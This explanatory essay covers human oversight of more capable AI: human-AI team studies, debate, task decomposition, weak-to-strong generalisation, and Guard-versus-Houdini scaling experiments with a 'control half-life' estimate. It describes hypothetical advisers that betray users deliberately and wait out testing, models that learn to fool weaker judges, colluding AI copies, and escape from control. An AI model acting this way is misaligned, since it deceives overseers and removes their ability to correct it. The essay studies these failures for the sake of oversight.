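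Governments can learn faster by trying a policy in some regions and not in others. This would work for a school programme, but not for a new currency or constitution, which has to apply to the whole country. If a superintelligence recommended a constitution, the people who adopted it might all be dead before anyone could tell whether the advice was good.

People would probably be least careful with the help that is hardest to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify independently.

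### Working with an AI that is better at the task

People already have some experience with advisers that outperform them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's models existed. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

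When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence level made no significant difference.

A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed. They suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. If so, people would be very poor at deciding when to trust a superintelligence.

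Recent medical studies mostly show the same pattern with much better AI. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 participants, nearly all of them doctors, difficult written cases of kidney disease and counted how often the right diagnosis was among their top three. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 70 clinicians with a system that compared their diagnosis with its own and commented on the differences. The table gives the results of both trials and of two earlier experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe.

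| Task | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Diagnosing kidney disease | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Diagnosis with a collaborative system | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |

One of the two figures for the collaborative system is for clinicians who gave their opinion before the AI did, and the other is for clinicians who gave it afterward. Neither differed significantly from the AI's own score, so a well-designed system may let people keep most of the AI's advantage. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial that gave doctors ordinary access to a language model. Those doctors scored 76% and doctors without the model scored 74%, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors.

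In the kidney trial, the doctors lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice. They answered each case before seeing a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5. They corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that they initially got wrong and GPT-5 got right. Of the 69 initially correct answers, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

Other doctors have been much too trusting. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

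The radiologists could judge the product by its track record, as Goldman recommends. A product that erred at random in 30% of cases would have had only about a 3% chance of getting the first ten right. The record was misleading because the researchers had arranged it, and a dishonest adviser might do the same.

Seeing how an AI reached its answer may not help doctors notice a mistake. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a study of rare blood diseases, doctors who received a biased answer from a model often did no better than before, or did worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

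Combining everyone's answers by a fixed rule can work better than letting one person decide. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI alone, because people and AI make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

This benefit would shrink as AI improved. If advisers' errors are independent, the best way to combine their answers to a yes-or-no question is to weight each adviser by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that the adviser is right. A person who is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and an AI that is right 95% of the time gets 2.94, so it takes four such people to outvote the AI. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, it takes nine.

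In chess, people had less to add to human-computer teams as the programs improved. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult computers. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. They were good at choosing which program to consult and when. Chess programs have since become so strong that people can rarely improve on their moves. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days over a move, nearly all games now end in draws.

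### When to overrule a better adviser

Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time and a person is right 70% of the time. If the person overrules the adviser in a randomly chosen 10% of cases, their accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%.

Overruling the adviser improves accuracy only in cases where the person is more likely to be right. Suppose that in 4% of cases the adviser is right only half of the time and the person is still right 70% of the time. If she could recognise these cases and overruled the adviser only in them, accuracy would rise by just 0.8 percentage points, to 95.8%.

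The case so far for nearly always following the adviser treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that each right answer is worth 1 and an ordinary mistake is worth 0, but that once in every 10,000 decisions the adviser deliberately gives a disastrous answer worth −5,000. This is one of its 500 wrong answers, so the adviser is still exactly 95% accurate. Suppose also that the disaster can happen only in the 100 decisions with the most at stake, and that people know which ones these are.

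| What the person does | Accuracy | Expected value of 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the adviser | 95% | 4,500 |
| Overrules it in a random 10% of cases | 92.5% | 4,750 |
| Always decides alone | 70% | 7,000 |
| Decides alone in the 100 cases with the most at stake | 94.75% | About 9,475 |

Following the most accurate adviser in every case now gives the worst result. The person does best by following it in ordinary cases and deciding alone when the stakes are high.

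This advice is right only if the danger comes from deliberate harm. Suppose that honest mistakes in the 100 most important decisions also cost 5,000 each. A person deciding alone would make about 30 of them and lose 150,000. A person following the adviser would suffer about five, or six with the deliberate one, and lose at most 30,000. The person would then do better to follow the adviser, even though it was sure to betray them once.

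People can't tell from an accuracy figure which of these situations they are in. They would need to know how the adviser's mistakes are distributed and whether it makes them on purpose. Testing is not much help with an event this rare. Even if the disastrous answer came at random, a test of 1,000 decisions would have only about a 10% chance of including it, and an adviser that errs on purpose could wait until the test was over.

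### Debate between AI systems

People would often need to judge the answer itself, so researchers have looked for ways for a weak judge to supervise a stronger system, which they call scalable oversight. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one method in 2018, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. The judge might never find the flaw in an argument herself, but she might recognise it once the other debater pointed it out.

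*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading a debate helps people tell which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development is true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. People picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer and people could ask it questions.

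Debate helped, but more than two in five judges still chose the false statement, compared with the half expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy to 65.3%. AI judges weaker than the debaters gained much less from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler arrangement on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, another copy of it criticised or agreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising a correct answer, and the judge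 checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that a critic is most useful when it gives people something definite to check, such as an input that makes a program fail.

Debate can also be part of training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which a model was trained to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model judged its answers, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. Accuracy stayed near its peak when the model was also trained to act as a critic, rewarded for persuading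 the judge that a solution was wrong.

The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic could also fool the judge, which was biased towards long answers. In early experiments the criticisms got longer and longer, and the critic won almost every time. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved this, but a critic with so little room may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

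Two debaters trained to win have reasons to mislead the judge, so other researchers have tried making them cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weak judges did better in 10 of 12 conditions when the AI systems worked together to resolve their disagreement than when they debated. But cooperation might be a poor safeguard against dishonest systems, because they could agree on a lie. Copies of one superintelligence might do this even in a debate if they cared more about a shared aim than about winning.

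### Smaller parts and weaker supervisors

Another method is to break a task into parts that people can check. If an AI proposed a new pension system, one person could check the population forecasts, another the tax calculations, and another whether it was legal, so nobody would have to understand the whole proposal. Developers can also check a model's work one step at a time during training. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites research by Lightman and colleagues that found feedback on each step of a mathematical argument works significantly better than feedback on the final answer alone.

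False alarms are one difficulty. Suppose a proposal has 1,000 parts, one of which contains a serious mistake, and checkers catch 99% of mistakes but also object to 1% of sound parts. They will probably catch the serious mistake, but they will also object to about 10 sound parts, and someone who understands how the parts fit together must decide which objection matters.

A proposal can also mislead people even if every part of it is true. The AI might report 20 experiments accurately and leave out the five that went badly. Some arguments are so long and tangled that even an honest critic who knows the conclusion is wrong cannot find the faulty step. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and they are a problem for debate as well.

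The third approach accepts that supervisors will make mistakes and tries to train a model that doesn't copy them. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by training GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 became considerably better than its supervisor, though not as good as when it learned from correct answers. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. They measure it by the share of the gap that the strong model recovers:

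(trained model's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct training − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the trained model scores 75%, and the same model would score 90% after training on correct answers, the trained model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

This can work because the strong model already knows a lot about the task, and the supervisor's answers mainly show it which task to do. Random mistakes by the supervisor have no pattern for the model to learn. But if human supervisors always prefer confident answers, the model can learn to sound confident. A superintelligence could learn people's systematic mistakes very precisely, and training would then reward it for confirming their false beliefs.

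Supervisors can also read a model's written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### How the gap in ability changes the odds

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the supervised system pulls ahead. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it, and rated the players using the Elo system from chess. A Guard with rating *G* beats a Houdini with rating *H* with probability

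1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about one game in 11. The models also had a separate rating for general ability, which the researchers used to estimate how much a more capable model gains in each role.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
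| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge would be right half the time by tossing a coin. The estimates fall further as the supervised system gets stronger.

These estimates already use the best number of intermediate steps. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises one that is stronger still. Every step must succeed, so more steps help only if each becomes much safer. Suppose the game favours the Guard, the supervising system, by 400 points when the two sides are equally capable, and people want to supervise a system 400 points ahead of the first Guard. One step has a 50% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, each has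 a 76% chance, so both succeed about 58% of the time. With three equal steps, the overall chance falls to about 56%. If the game favours neither side, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

The games are simple, and the models that played them are much weaker than those of late 2026. Pretending to escape in a role-play is also very different from escaping, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about a superintelligence. The differences between the games are more useful. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage. In the backdoor game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the defender, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a faulty program that still passed its ordinary tests. People would be safer if they gave a superintelligence work that is more like the debate game than the backdoor game.

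Later experiments suggest that a large gap in ability does not always hurt the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that a model learned to fool a weaker judge sooner, but that an extra round of debate made up for this. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was much more capable than the judge. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, yet it judged answers considerably better with criticism from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could solve 62.5%. So people may be able to supervise a system far more capable than they are if an equally capable critic helps them, but they would have to rely on the critic.

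They would also have to succeed repeatedly, because developers keep building more capable systems. Engels and colleagues calculate a "control half-life", the time it takes for the chance that people are still in control to fall to 50%. If each new generation of systems has a 10% chance of escaping control for good, the half-life is about 6.6 generations. That is less than seven years if a new generation arrives every year, and about 33 years if one arrives every five years.
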